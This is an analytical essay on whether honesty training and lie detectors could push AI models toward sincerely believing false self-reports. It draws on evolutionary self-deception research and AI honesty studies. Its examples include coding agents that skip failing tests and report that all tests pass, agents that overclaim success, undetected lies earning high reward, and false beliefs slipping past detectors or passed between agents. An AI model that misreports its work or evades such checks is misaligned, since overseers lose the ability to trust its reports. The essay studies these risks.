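# Honesty training as selection pressure toward AI self-deception

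## What honesty, lying and self-deception mean for a trained model

Honesty training is any training that rewards an AI model for honest-seeming statements, or penalises it for statements that a judge takes to be lies. Developers have good reason to want it, since people increasingly rely on what models report about their own work. But it may also encourage self-deception. The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because a person who believes a falsehood shows fewer signs of lying. Training, like evolution, exerts a selection pressure because it tends to keep whatever scores better, whether or not anyone intended it. So a model with a flattering false belief about itself might outscore a model that admits the truth.

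Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands, is working on a software project. The project has 200 tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Four of them keep failing. The agent marks those four to be skipped and runs the suite again, which now finishes without an error, with 196 tests passed and 4 skipped. The user asks whether all the tests passed.

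The agent could answer, "No, I skipped four that were failing," which is an honest admission. It could lie by answering, "Yes, all tests pass," while believing this is false. It could give an evasive answer, such as "The suite now runs without errors," which is true but leaves the user to draw the wrong conclusion. Or it could use the same words as the lie, "Yes, all tests pass," and believe them, perhaps because it relies on the clean final run and no longer takes the skipped tests into account. This last reply is a sincere falsehood, a false statement that the speaker believes.

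In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents against the agents' own records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). They also studied 339 claims from cases where an agent backed down when a user challenged it. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved, often alongside real work. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done".

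The blatant version looks much less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested fourteen agent configurations on small projects, each containing a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. The two results don't conflict, because these tasks were short and constructed, and the count covered only one narrow kind of misreport. Together they suggest that the usual misreport is an overclaim built on a partial success. In those cases, it is hard to tell whether the agent "knew" it was overclaiming.

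The record of an agent's work sometimes helps show whether a false claim was deceptive. In 184 of the 300 pieces of failed work in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), the agent's last test run had passed and its closing message claimed success. In at least 43 of the 300, the agent's own test output had named a test that the hidden grader later failed. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, bases a rule on this kind of evidence. If the agent saw only passing tests and reported them accurately, a hidden failure counts as an implementation error. To count as deception, the record must contain evidence that the agent was aware of the problem and contradicted it. The rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it has no separate category for self-deception. An agent that saw the four failures and then came to believe that everything had passed would probably be classified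 as deceptive, because its record would look just like a liar's.

### Honest, truthful, undeluded

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a long proposal for standards that AI statements should meet, supply the definitions needed to keep these cases apart. A system is truthful if what it states is true, honest if what it states is what it believes, and undeluded if what it believes is true. With $S$ ranging over statements:

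$$\text{Truthful}: \ \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

$$\text{Honest}: \ \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

$$\text{Undeluded}: \ \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. If it states $S$, it believes $S$ because it is honest, and $S$ is true because everything an undeluded system believes is true. Without the assumption that the system is undeluded, honesty shows only that it believes $S$. It can then state a sincere falsehood, as when an agent states that all tests passed, believes it, and is wrong.

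| Reply | What the agent takes to be so | Honest | Truthful | Undeluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission: "No, I skipped four that were failing" | Four tests were failing and it skipped them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lie: "Yes, all tests pass" | Four tests were failing and it skipped them | No | No | Yes |
| Evasion: "The suite now runs without errors" | Four tests were failing and it skipped them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
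| Sincere falsehood: "Yes, all tests pass" | All tests passed | Yes | No | No |

The evasive answer and the admission score the same under these definitions, which is a limitation. Evans and colleagues point out that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements would trivially satisfy all three, so a developer also has to aim for informative answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. By this definition, a statement the speaker believes is not a lie, even if it is false or misleading. A lie can also happen to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing him to be elsewhere, and the comrade turns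 out to be there. Apart from such rare cases, a lie is a false statement that the speaker does not believe, made to mislead. Evans and colleagues instead use the word for a false statement that is strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little regard for truth, whatever the speaker believes. They did so because it was unclear to them whether the systems of 2021 had beliefs, and because the harm is much the same either way. But their usage could also count the agent's sincere falsehood as a lie, which would remove the distinction this section needs between lying and sincerely saying something false.

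All this assumes that we can say what a model believes, which some researchers doubt. Evans and colleagues suggest attributing to a system the beliefs that predict its behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. For instance, an agent that believes the four tests failed might avoid building on the code they cover. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use a simpler test. They ask a model a question under pressure to lie, then ask it again several times in neutral terms, and treat a consistent neutral answer as the model's belief. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts that belief, they count it as a lie. They record evasions separately, and these don't lower the honesty score, which is one minus the share of lies.

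Under that procedure, a lying coding agent may well answer differently when the pressure is removed, and the contradiction reveals the lie. A coding agent that believes its false report repeats that all tests passed, and the procedure scores it as honest but inaccurate. That score is correct by the definitions. The difficulty is that honesty requires a statement to match a belief, so a system can meet the requirement by changing either one. Evans and colleagues call a change in belief "strategic delusion" when a reward for the false statement causes it.

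### Two accounts of self-deception

Self-deception means holding a false belief because it serves the holder, despite evidence that the holder has or could easily get. An agent can also sincerely say something false without deceiving itself, for example because it misread a log. Philosophers have long disagreed about how self-deception is possible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an intentionalist account, which models self-deception on one person deceiving another. The deceiver knows the truth and sets out to make the victim believe the opposite. If deceiver and victim are the same person, two paradoxes follow. The static paradox concerns the resulting state of mind, in which the same person believes, as deceiver, that the tests failed and, as victim, that they passed. The dynamic paradox concerns the process, since a trick hardly works on someone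 who knows exactly what it is.

Defenders of the intentionalist account answer by dividing the person, either into parts of a mind that hide things from each other or into earlier and later selves. The second kind of division is certainly possible. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) imagines a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day, knowing this is false, then reads the entry weeks later and believes it. But as Mele says, this is very different from the ordinary case, such as the husband who can't see that his wife is having an affair.

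On Mele's account, ordinary self-deception happens when wanting something to be true biases how a person handles the evidence, which leads to a false belief. It requires neither the plan nor the double belief. Mele describes four ways this can happen, and each has a counterpart in the coding agent's work. A person may explain away evidence against the favoured belief, as the agent would if it blamed the four failures on a faulty test environment. A person may read contrary evidence as support, as the agent would if it took the failures as proof that the tests were out of date and its new code was right. A person may focus on the welcome evidence, which here is the 196 passes and the clean last line. Or a person may gather evidence selectively, as the agent would if it reran only the parts of the suite that were likely to pass. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means reasoning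 toward a wanted conclusion by stressing the evidence for it and playing down the evidence against it.

Mele gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for entering self-deception: the belief is false; the person treats the relevant data in a motivationally biased way; this treatment causes the belief by a normal route; and the data the person has at the time better support the opposite belief. He doesn't regard the last condition as necessary, because someone who avoids looking may end up with evidence that favours the false belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later added that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance of being wrong, and that the belief comes from reflective reasoning that the person wrongly thinks is properly directed. These additions would be hard to check in a model, and although the original four are easier to check,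 they require a motive.

It isn't obvious that a model wants anything, so an account of self-deception that doesn't require desires or plans is useful here. Krstić (2025) offers one in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*. He objects that on Mele's account people can deceive themselves by mere mistake, whereas deceiving is something one succeeds at. He proposes replacing intention with function, so that self-deception occurs when a person's behaviour has the function of misleading and misleads that same person. He means the account to cover deception in biology as well. If training had preserved an agent's habit of overlooking failures because the resulting reports scored well, the habit would not be a mere mistake, even if the agent had no wish to look good. One could still dispute whether its function was to mislead or just to score well.

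The question about training needs only the account based on biased handling of evidence, which does not require a model to plan to fool itself. Mele, discussing Trivers, also gives a reason to leave out the double belief. If self-deception helps by removing the signs of lying, a hidden true belief is a liability, because it might produce those signs. The same applies to a model under a lie detector, meaning any method that judges, from a model's text or internal activity, whether the model disbelieves what it is saying. A model that kept a hidden true belief would still have the disbelief that the detector looks for.

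### How training changes a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights, first so that it predicts human writing well. They then use reinforcement learning, which Evans and colleagues describe as a loop of three steps. The model generates an answer to a prompt, with some random variation so that it tries alternatives. The answer receives a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

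Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, give a truthful answer a reward of 1, a lie that their detector misses a reward of 2, and a lie that it catches a reward of −1. They assume that raters prefer the deceptive answer when they don't notice the deception, so an undetected lie gets the highest reward. Suppose the coding agent answers the question about the tests four times, with two admissions, one undetected lie and one detected lie. The average reward is 0.75. The method they call GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The undetected lie is 1.25 above the average, each admission is 0.25 above, and the detected lie is 1.75 below. The update therefore makes the admissions slightly more likely, the undetected lie much more likely, and the detected lie less likely. With these rewards, lying earns a higher average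 reward than telling the truth whenever the detector catches fewer than one lie in three.

GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, which limits what the model can learn this way. Training then maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of the drift, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some methods skip the sampling. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, one chosen and one rejected, so the model has much less opportunity to discover new ways of scoring well.

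Neither method distinguishes the weights that control what a model says from those that control what it believes, so training can raise the score by changing either.

### Forms of honesty training

The simplest form of honesty training is imitation, in which developers collect honest answers and adjust the model's weights until it produces answers like them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes fine-tuning on conversations that all end in an honest answer, often after an instruction that pushes the model toward dishonesty. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also raised honesty scores in these experiments. But the benefit largely disappeared when answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, replaced the original ones, which suggests that the models may have picked up the views in the original answers as well as, or instead of, a habit of saying what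 they believed. This is a general weakness of imitation, because an answer that was honest for whoever wrote it may not be honest for the model that learns to repeat it.

Developers can instead reward answers that human or automated raters judge to be honest. Raters can't see beliefs, so in practice they judge whether the answer fits the evidence they have, and they miss things. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, each agent's report and the record of its work, and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 59.71% of those that the human annotators had marked, and 86.98% with a method built on the researchers' catalogue of typical misreports. Raters who don't look at the record will do worse, because they reward the report rather than the work. Yang and colleagues mention a model trained to simulate software environments that learned to add assurances of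 success to its output, which raised its scores from an automated judge but not its accuracy.

The remaining form penalises answers that a lie detector flags. Cundy and Gleave train their detector on a small share of the data, 5% by default, that has reliable labels. The detector is a simple statistical classifier that estimates whether an answer is deceptive from the activity in a middle layer of the original model. Flagged answers go to an expensive, careful rater, who marks down confirmed lies, and the rest go to cheap raters. For the coding agent, this would mean that "Yes, all tests pass" earns a low score if the internal activity resembles that of known lies, and a high score otherwise. However, their labels define a deceptive answer as one that the earlier conversation directly contradicts, rather than one that the model disbelieves. The two definitions agree if the model has read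 its context correctly, but if an agent's log shows four skipped tests and the agent still believes that everything passed, its answer is deceptive only under the first definition.

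## The evolutionary theory of self-deception and its evidence in people

The idea that lie detection can favour false belief comes from evolutionary biology. Trivers sketched it in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). If deceit is common among animals, he reasoned, natural selection will favour animals that spot it. This will in turn favour deceivers who are unconscious of some of their own motives, because a deceiver who doesn't know what he is doing can't give it away. The assumption that selection always favours more accurate pictures of the world, he concluded, "must be a very naive view of mental evolution". Time's *Why You Do What You Do*, an early press report on sociobiology, quoted that conclusion, along with the zoologist Richard Alexander, who thought selection had probably worked against people becoming conscious of their selfish motives.

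Experimental evidence took decades to arrive. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, a report on some of the later experiments, Trivers was a theorist and didn't test the idea until he met von Hippel. Few experimental psychologists knew of it, and most thought self-esteem or motivation was enough to explain why people flatter themselves. Von Hippel and Trivers set out the full theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints critics' commentaries alongside its main articles.

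### How believing a falsehood could help a deceiver

Suppose a job applicant scored in the bottom half on a reasoning test but tells an interviewer that she scored near the top. If she knows this is false, she may give herself away. She may be nervous because she won't get the job if she is caught, and trying to hide her nervousness may make her seem stiff or rehearsed. She must also remember her real result, keep it out of the conversation, and invent details that fit the false one. Psychologists call this extra mental work cognitive load. In his chapter *Deceit and Self-Deception*, Trivers lists nervousness, signs of control and cognitive load as the cues available when strangers meet, and considers cognitive load the most important.

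Lying does produce these cues, but most are weak. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates covering 158 possible cues. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming than truth-tellers, told less compelling stories and seemed more tense, but many of the behaviours had little or no link to lying. The cues were stronger when speakers were motivated to succeed and when they were lying about something they had done wrong.

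The interviewer loses something by hiring the wrong person, so he gains from noticing any signs of deception. Trivers points out that deceivers often end up much worse off when they are caught, which strengthens selection for deceiving well. As listeners get better at detecting deception, it therefore becomes more valuable to conceal it well.

If the applicant has instead come to believe that she did well, she has no lie to be nervous about, nothing to suppress, and only one version of events to keep in mind. She makes the same false claim with the manner of someone telling the truth, because she believes it.

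Von Hippel and Trivers claim that self-deception has two further benefits. The first is milder punishment, since an interviewer who later sees the test results may treat a sincere mistake more leniently than a lie. The second is that people who overrate themselves can display more confidence than their abilities warrant, which von Hippel and Trivers argue brings many social advantages. An interviewer who can't measure ability directly may use confidence as a guide to it, even when he doesn't suspect any applicant of lying. This second benefit therefore doesn't depend on lie detection, which matters for interpreting the later experiments because most of them concern confidence.

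A comparison of payoffs shows how the benefits have to add up. Let $G$ be what the applicant gains if the interviewer believes her, and $P$ what she loses if he catches her in a knowing lie. Let $P'$ be the smaller loss if he rejects a false claim that she sincerely believes. The interviewer disbelieves a knowing liar with probability $p$ and a sincere believer with probability $q$. Lying costs effort $c$, and holding the false belief costs $k$, for example because she stops practising for the next test. Believing the falsehood then pays better than lying when

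$$(p-q)(G+P) + q(P-P') + c > k$$

The terms on the left are the value of being caught less often, the value of milder punishment, and the effort saved. Extra confidence would lower $q$. For selection to favour the false belief, holding it would also have to be more beneficial than admitting the truth. In some situations, lying would be worse than honesty but sincerely believing the false claim would be better, so self-deception might lead people to make false claims where nobody would risk a lie.

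### How people come to hold the convenient belief

The theory also has to explain how people come to hold the false belief. Von Hippel and Trivers treat self-deception as a family of processes, many of which resemble the ways people mislead each other. Someone can mislead a colleague by withholding information, slanting it, or misreporting what happened, and people can mislead themselves in much the same ways.

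The first opportunity for self-deception comes while a person is still gathering evidence. Von Hippel and Trivers cite *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), in which Ditto and Lopez gave people a saliva test for an invented enzyme deficiency. The test strip never changed colour. When an unchanged strip meant bad news, people waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. They demanded more evidence when they disliked the result. The applicant would be doing the same thing if she kept taking practice tests until she got a good score and then stopped.

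People can also reinterpret evidence that they have already seen. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and reported holding its original view more strongly afterwards. People can also revise their memories. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Conway and Ross followed students who took a study-skills course that did little for their grades. Afterwards, the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the course look like a success.

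People who rationalise misrepresent their reasons for an action. Snyder, Kleck and colleagues (1979), in *Avoidance of the Handicapped*, let people choose between two places to watch a film, one of them beside a person with a disability. People avoided that person more often when the two places showed different films and they could explain their choice as a preference for one film. The experiment can't show whether they deceived themselves or only wanted an excuse to give others. *Inventing Stories* (Chrobak and Zaragoza, 2008) comes closer to showing a lie turn into a belief. Witnesses were pressed to make up events that had never happened, and some later reported those events as memories without being pressed.

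These findings help explain the convenient belief but provide little evidence about its purpose, because in most of the studies participants had no audience to persuade. A broadly supportive commentary published with the 2011 article also noted that the evidence mostly concerned what happens within a person, since few experiments had yet looked at self-deception between people.

### What the critics said in 2011

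Von Hippel and Trivers answered the commentaries in *Reflections on Self-Deception* (2011). They sorted the criticisms into ten questions, including how well people detect lies, whether self-deception has disadvantages and what the self is, and concluded that none required a major change to the theory. I think their case is weaker than they suggest on some of these questions.

The evidence on lie detection is the hardest for the theory to explain. If listeners can barely recognise a lie, a liar has little to gain from believing it. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges, and found that people classified 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of lies as lies and 61% of truths as truths.

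These figures give a rough estimate of the benefit. If a self-deceived speaker looks exactly like a truthful one, then $p$ is 0.47 and $q$ is 0.39, so believing the falsehood lowers the chance of being disbelieved by only 8 percentage points. Suppose the job is worth 100 to the applicant, and she loses 50 if caught in a lie, 20 if found to be sincerely wrong, and 5 through the effort of lying. Self-deception then gains her 12 from being caught less often, 11.7 from milder punishment and 5 from saved effort, so it beats lying if the false belief does her less than 28.7 of harm. The payoffs are invented, but they show that the theory can survive poor lie detection if the other two benefits, which make up 16.7 of the 28.7, are real.

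Von Hippel and Trivers reply that laboratory studies underestimate how well people detect lies, because in most of them the lies have few consequences, the listener is a stranger, and nobody can ask follow-up questions. The finding that cues grow stronger when speakers are motivated supports their point about consequences. Their point about questioning has weaker support. Levine and McCornack (2001) describe a "probing effect" in which questioning makes listeners more inclined to believe a speaker but not much better at spotting lies. Listeners in ordinary life can also check facts and talk to other people, but those methods expose a false claim whether or not the speaker believes it.

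Another objection is that self-deception may benefit the self-deceiver directly, with persuasion at most a side effect. People may overrate themselves because it feels good or keeps them going. Defenders of the theory reply that this does not explain why selection would preserve a taste for pleasant falsehoods if they had no other benefit. *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (Pinker, 2011) strengthens that reply but narrows the theory. Pinker argues that if an animal would do better by trying harder, selection can make it readier to act without giving it a false picture of its chances. A false picture is useful only when an audience might detect deception. By this standard, many of the flattering biases in the 2011 article are not self-deception.

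Pinker also insists that self-deception requires two representations, one accurate and one inaccurate. Von Hippel and Trivers describe such divisions between conscious and unconscious memories, conscious and unconscious attitudes, and automatic and controlled processes. The classic experiment is Gur and Sackeim's *Self-Deception: A Concept in Search of a Phenomenon* (1979). They played people recordings of their own and others' voices while measuring their skin conductance, which rises more at the sound of one's own voice. Some people failed to identify their own voice although their skin responded to it. This suggests that part of the system had registered the truth, but it falls far short of showing that one part had deceived another. Von Hippel and Trivers don't rest the theory on such cases. Like Mele, they think that stopping a search for information at a convenient moment can be enough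 for self-deception.

Kurzban (2011) objects to the term in *Two Problems with "Self-Deception"*. He accepts that being wrong can be a social advantage. But if the mind consists of many specialised systems, some of which hold information that others lack, there may be no single self to deceive. The system that talks to other people might hold a false belief because the belief is useful for that purpose. Kurzban's account changes the description more than the prediction, since the speaker still sincerely asserts something false and gains by it. Years later, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier similarly told Scientific American that the whole concept was misleading.

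Mercier's main objection, in *Self-Deception: Adaptation or By-Product?* (2011), is that false beliefs can damage a speaker's ability to get a message across. Listeners can check claims, and a speaker who is repeatedly wrong loses credibility. The applicant who believes in her own brilliance may also take a job that she can't do. Mercier also argues that the biases have other sources, including people's tendency to look for reasons that support what they already think.

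Temporary self-deception would limit these drawbacks. The commentary that noted the lack of social evidence proposed that people keep the truth out of reach while they are deceiving someone and recover it afterwards. It also proposed that they deceive themselves more when detection is more likely, such as when they face several listeners or someone of higher status. It reported early results in which low-status people kept information from themselves when they had a motive to deceive a high-status person, but not when they had a motive to deceive an equal. A bias that appears when the risk of detection is higher would be much harder to explain as a general wish to feel good.

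Dunning (2011) wanted the theory tested before anyone promoted it. His commentary, *Get Thee to a Laboratory*, also offers a rival explanation, that people may deceive others best by not caring whether what they say is true. The applicant would then say whatever sounded good, without believing that she did well or keeping her real score in mind. She might show as few signs of lying as a sincere believer.

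### Wanting to persuade changes what people believe

Later experiments responded to the challenge. They bear on two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that people who want to persuade others come to believe what they are going to say. The second is that this change in belief makes them more persuasive.

In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, the most direct follow-up to the 2011 article, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) asked 306 online participants to write a persuasive piece about a man called Mark. They paid some to make him seem likeable and some to make him seem unlikeable, and asked the rest to convey whatever impression they formed. Participants learned about Mark from a series of short videos, which they could stop watching at any break. For some, the videos began with his good behaviour and became less flattering, and for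 others the order was reversed. People paid to praise Mark stopped sooner if the flattering videos came first, and they ended up with a higher opinion of him. People paid to criticise him showed a similar pattern in the other direction. This is the kind of convenient stopping the theory describes, but the participants were forming beliefs about a stranger rather than themselves, and thinking well of a stranger does them little harm.

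In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele gave participants a mentally demanding task, then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others that they had performed better than the rest. Before any persuading began, the researchers privately asked everyone how well they thought they had done. Those who expected to persuade were significantly more confident than the control group. The groups were assigned at random, so real differences in ability can't easily explain the gap. Because the answers were private, participants who only meant to boast to the others also had no need to boast to the experimenters.

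*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020), which von Hippel co-wrote, tested how the wish to persuade affects both confidence and the search for information. The researchers paid some participants to form accurate beliefs about their performance on a test, and others to convince a group that they had done well. They also varied whether participants could gather information about how they had done. Participants who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their performance, and when they could look for feedback, they searched in a way that tended to bring good news. The experiment therefore links the wish to persuade with biased search, one of the routes to false belief in the 2011 theory.

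*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) tested whether this happens outside the laboratory, among experienced debaters at international competitions who were randomly assigned to argue for or against a motion. The debaters' beliefs about relevant facts shifted toward their assigned side, as did their confidence in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing arguments from both sides and when the payment for accurate answers was ten times higher. The result with higher payment makes it unlikely that the debaters were merely staying in character. But the study doesn't show that they changed their minds *in order to* persuade. People who spend time thinking up arguments for one side can recall more of them, and may be convinced by them whether or not this helps in the debate.

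An experiment on legal bargaining suggests that self-serving beliefs can hurt the people who hold them. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of participants the same materials from a lawsuit and had them negotiate a settlement, with costs for delay. When participants knew which side they were on before reading the case, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their side only after reading it. Knowing their role had apparently shaped how they read the evidence, to the detriment of both sides. Self-deception didn't help them persuade the other party, who had a convenient belief of their own, and an evolutionary theory of self-deception has to account for such losses as well as the benefits.

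### Whether the changed belief persuades anyone

The second claim is harder to test because confident people may also be more talented or charming, which could itself make them persuasive. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014) found that students who overrated themselves were also overrated by their peers, while the underconfident were underrated. This fits the theory, but the same pattern would appear if some students made a better impression on everyone, including themselves. The same problem affects a study of teenage boys, described in Scientific American, in which overconfidence about sport predicted greater popularity over time. Overconfidence about intelligence did not. The researchers suggested that cleverness may have mattered less than sport to boys of that age, which is plausible but was proposed after the result was known.

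Schwardmann and van der Weele dealt with this problem by giving participants a noisy signal of their performance, meaning feedback that was informative but partly random. Take two people with the same score, one of whom happens to get good news and the other bad news. The first will tend to be more confident, and the difference between them is a matter of luck. If interviewers then rate the lucky person more highly, the added confidence is a good candidate for the cause. Among people with equal scores, the effect of confidence on ratings is

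$$\frac{\text{average rating after good news} - \text{average rating after bad news}}{\text{average confidence after good news} - \text{average confidence after bad news}}$$

For instance, if good news raised confidence by 20 points and ratings by 4, each point of confidence would add 0.2 to the rating. This calculation assumes that the news affects ratings only through confidence, but good news might also make people more persuasive by improving their mood. With that caveat, the result supports the second claim, since more confident participants were more persuasive in the face-to-face meetings that followed.

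Soldà and colleagues likewise report that the confidence produced by motivated reasoning made people more persuasive. In the experiment with the videos of Mark, readers found the essays more convincing when the writers thought more favourably of the position they were paid to argue. But a writer who had seen mostly flattering videos may also have had better material. And since the readers saw only text, the essays can't have been more convincing because their writers showed fewer bodily signs of lying, such as a nervous manner or strained voice.

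These experiments support the confidence benefit of self-deception better than they support the original argument about avoiding detection. That argument compares a knowing liar with a sincere believer who makes the same false claim to the same audience. The experiments mostly compare more confident people with less confident ones, and extra confidence may persuade listeners who never consider that anyone might be lying.

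*Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) also complicates the claim about milder punishment. Participants judged people who expressed confidence either in words or through their manner, and then learned how those people had performed. Overconfidence helped at first in both cases. After learning the results, participants thought worse of people who had made overconfident claims in words than of cautious people. Those who had only seemed confident kept their advantage, perhaps because nobody could hold them to a specific claim. The experiment didn't compare sincere claims with lies, so sincerity might still earn some leniency. But a false statement that others can check may damage the speaker's reputation even if she believed it. This agrees with Mercier's view, reported by Scientific American, that overconfidence may backfire in the long run.

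The first claim has more support than the second. Random assignment changed people's beliefs in several settings, including one with experienced debaters and substantial payments for accuracy. The evidence that believing a claim makes people more persuasive is encouraging, especially where researchers randomly varied confidence, but it comes from fewer experiments and mostly concerns confidence.

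Neither claim shows that self-deception *evolved* to deceive others. People might learn the habit from experience, by finding that conviction is persuasive. The bias might also be a by-product of how people reason, as Mercier holds, and happen to be useful in an interview. A trait can be useful today without having spread because of that use, and experiments on modern participants can't measure how many descendants overconfident ancestral people left. Better evidence would come from features that only the evolutionary theory predicts, such as self-deception that grows with the listener's skill at catching lies and fades once the listener has gone.

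## The case that honesty training favours false self-beliefs

The reasoning behind the evolutionary theory doesn't depend on genes, and could apply to anything that benefits from looking good and is penalised for lying. *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves* (Christiano, 2016) makes the argument in these general terms, though Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was writing about people. He suggests that many of their apparent biases come from "a strong desire to look good and a limited ability to lie", and that tracking reality may not even be the main function of conscious beliefs.

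A language model may not desire anything, but honesty training can put it in a similar position to a person with a motive for self-deception, by rewarding flattering self-reports while penalising lies.

### The argument applied to AI

In their account of strategic delusion, Evans and colleagues argue that if training rewards an AI system for both honesty and a false statement, it also rewards believing the falsehood, even if nobody intended this. The system doesn't need to scheme, despite what the name may suggest, because the reward selects for the false belief.

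Evans and colleagues also describe how a developer could deliberately induce a false belief in a system, then deploy it where the delusion misleads users the most and causes the system itself the least trouble. This would be especially easy if developers could change a belief temporarily, on demand. A system might even learn to change its own beliefs whenever it was about to state a falsehood. For these reasons, among others, they think that developers should aim for truthful systems and not rely on honesty alone.

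A related problem arises when several AI systems work together. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company spokesperson who believes what she says while other staff know it is false. Suppose one agent edits the code and passes a summary to a second agent, which talks to the user. If the summary leaves out the four skipped tests, the second agent will sincerely report that everything passed, and a lie detector used on it will detect no lie. Whether this counts as *self*-deception depends on whether the two agents count as one system. Kurzban raised much the same doubt about people.

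*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies Trivers's theory to the case that looks best for developers, in which they can reliably read an AI's beliefs and make sure it reports them accurately. Asking such a system about its plans would expose any plan it believed was dangerous. But if it believed a dangerous plan was safe, it would have no danger to report, and the people in charge would be unlikely to stop it.

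The idea also came up in a comment on Apollo Research's post *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), which asked what could still go wrong if developers learned to make models honest. The commenter gave the examples of tobacco executives who believe their work is morally justified and soldiers on both sides of a battlefield who believe their cause is just. Many of these people aren't lying. But someone who thinks selling tobacco is indefensible is unlikely to end up running a tobacco company, so the job selects for the convenient belief. An AI model might similarly gain influence because it sincerely but wrongly believed that giving it power was the best way to achieve its designers' aims. The commenter is probably Aidan O'Gara, since the comment mentions "my Hoodwinked paper" and *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) credits him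 with a study of models deceiving others in a game like Mafia.

This version doesn't require anyone's beliefs to change, since the executives may have believed in their work before they were hired. Likewise, a developer that trained several models and kept the one with the most impressive reports could select a false self-belief that arose by accident.

A co-author of the post replied that self-deception seemed much easier to solve than dishonesty. If honest AIs became convinced that bad goals were justified, people would probably give them less power or stop using them early on. This is a good reply about goals, because an honest system would state its goal and people could object. It works less well for false beliefs about facts, because a coding agent that wrongly believes it has finished the job reports nothing that would alarm its user. The commenter called self-deception a longer-term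 concern and agreed that making models honest should come first.

### What the argument assumes

The argument rests on five premises, any of which could fail while the others hold:

1. Flattering reports earn more reward than unflattering truths.
2. Developers sometimes catch lies and penalise them.
3. The lie detector responds to disbelief and not to falsity.
4. Training can produce the false belief.
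5. The false belief does little damage elsewhere.

Flattering reports will probably often earn higher reward. Cundy (2025), in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, explains that training on human feedback can reward deception when a model finds it easier to trick users than to solve their problem. Models can also give flattering reports about things other than finished work. *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* lists several forms of self-deception that may help people deceive others, including denying an ongoing deception, inflating oneself and telling false stories about one's intentions. A model could likewise deny taking a shortcut, overstate its abilities or give a respectable reason for something it did to raise its score. Raters can rerun a test suite, but they can't easily check a model's account of its own reasons. The pressure to deceive may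 therefore affect a model's beliefs about itself more than its beliefs about the world.

Developers must also catch enough lies to discourage lying, since a model that can lie without being penalised gains nothing by believing what it says. Lie detectors differ a lot in how many lies they catch, and Cundy reports that their accuracy is critical to whether training produces an honest model.

The argument depends largely on whether the detector responds to falsity or to disbelief. A rater who checks the coding agent's report against its log would mark down "Yes, all tests pass" if it were false, whether or not the agent believed it. A detector that measured only disbelief would penalise the statement only if the agent disbelieved it. Real detectors may respond to some of each, because their training labels often mix falsity with disbelief. But a developer who improved a detector until it tracked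 disbelief perfectly would make the argument's premise exactly true.

There is less evidence that training can produce the relevant belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses models that researchers trained to believe the user was a particular gender without directly revealing that belief. The belief still affected how the models behaved, which suggests that training had changed more than what they would say. But the belief was about the user rather than the model, and the researchers had instilled it deliberately. According to the paper, it is also hard to verify that a model has acquired a false belief if it no longer shows that belief, and a change in behaviour might only be role-play.

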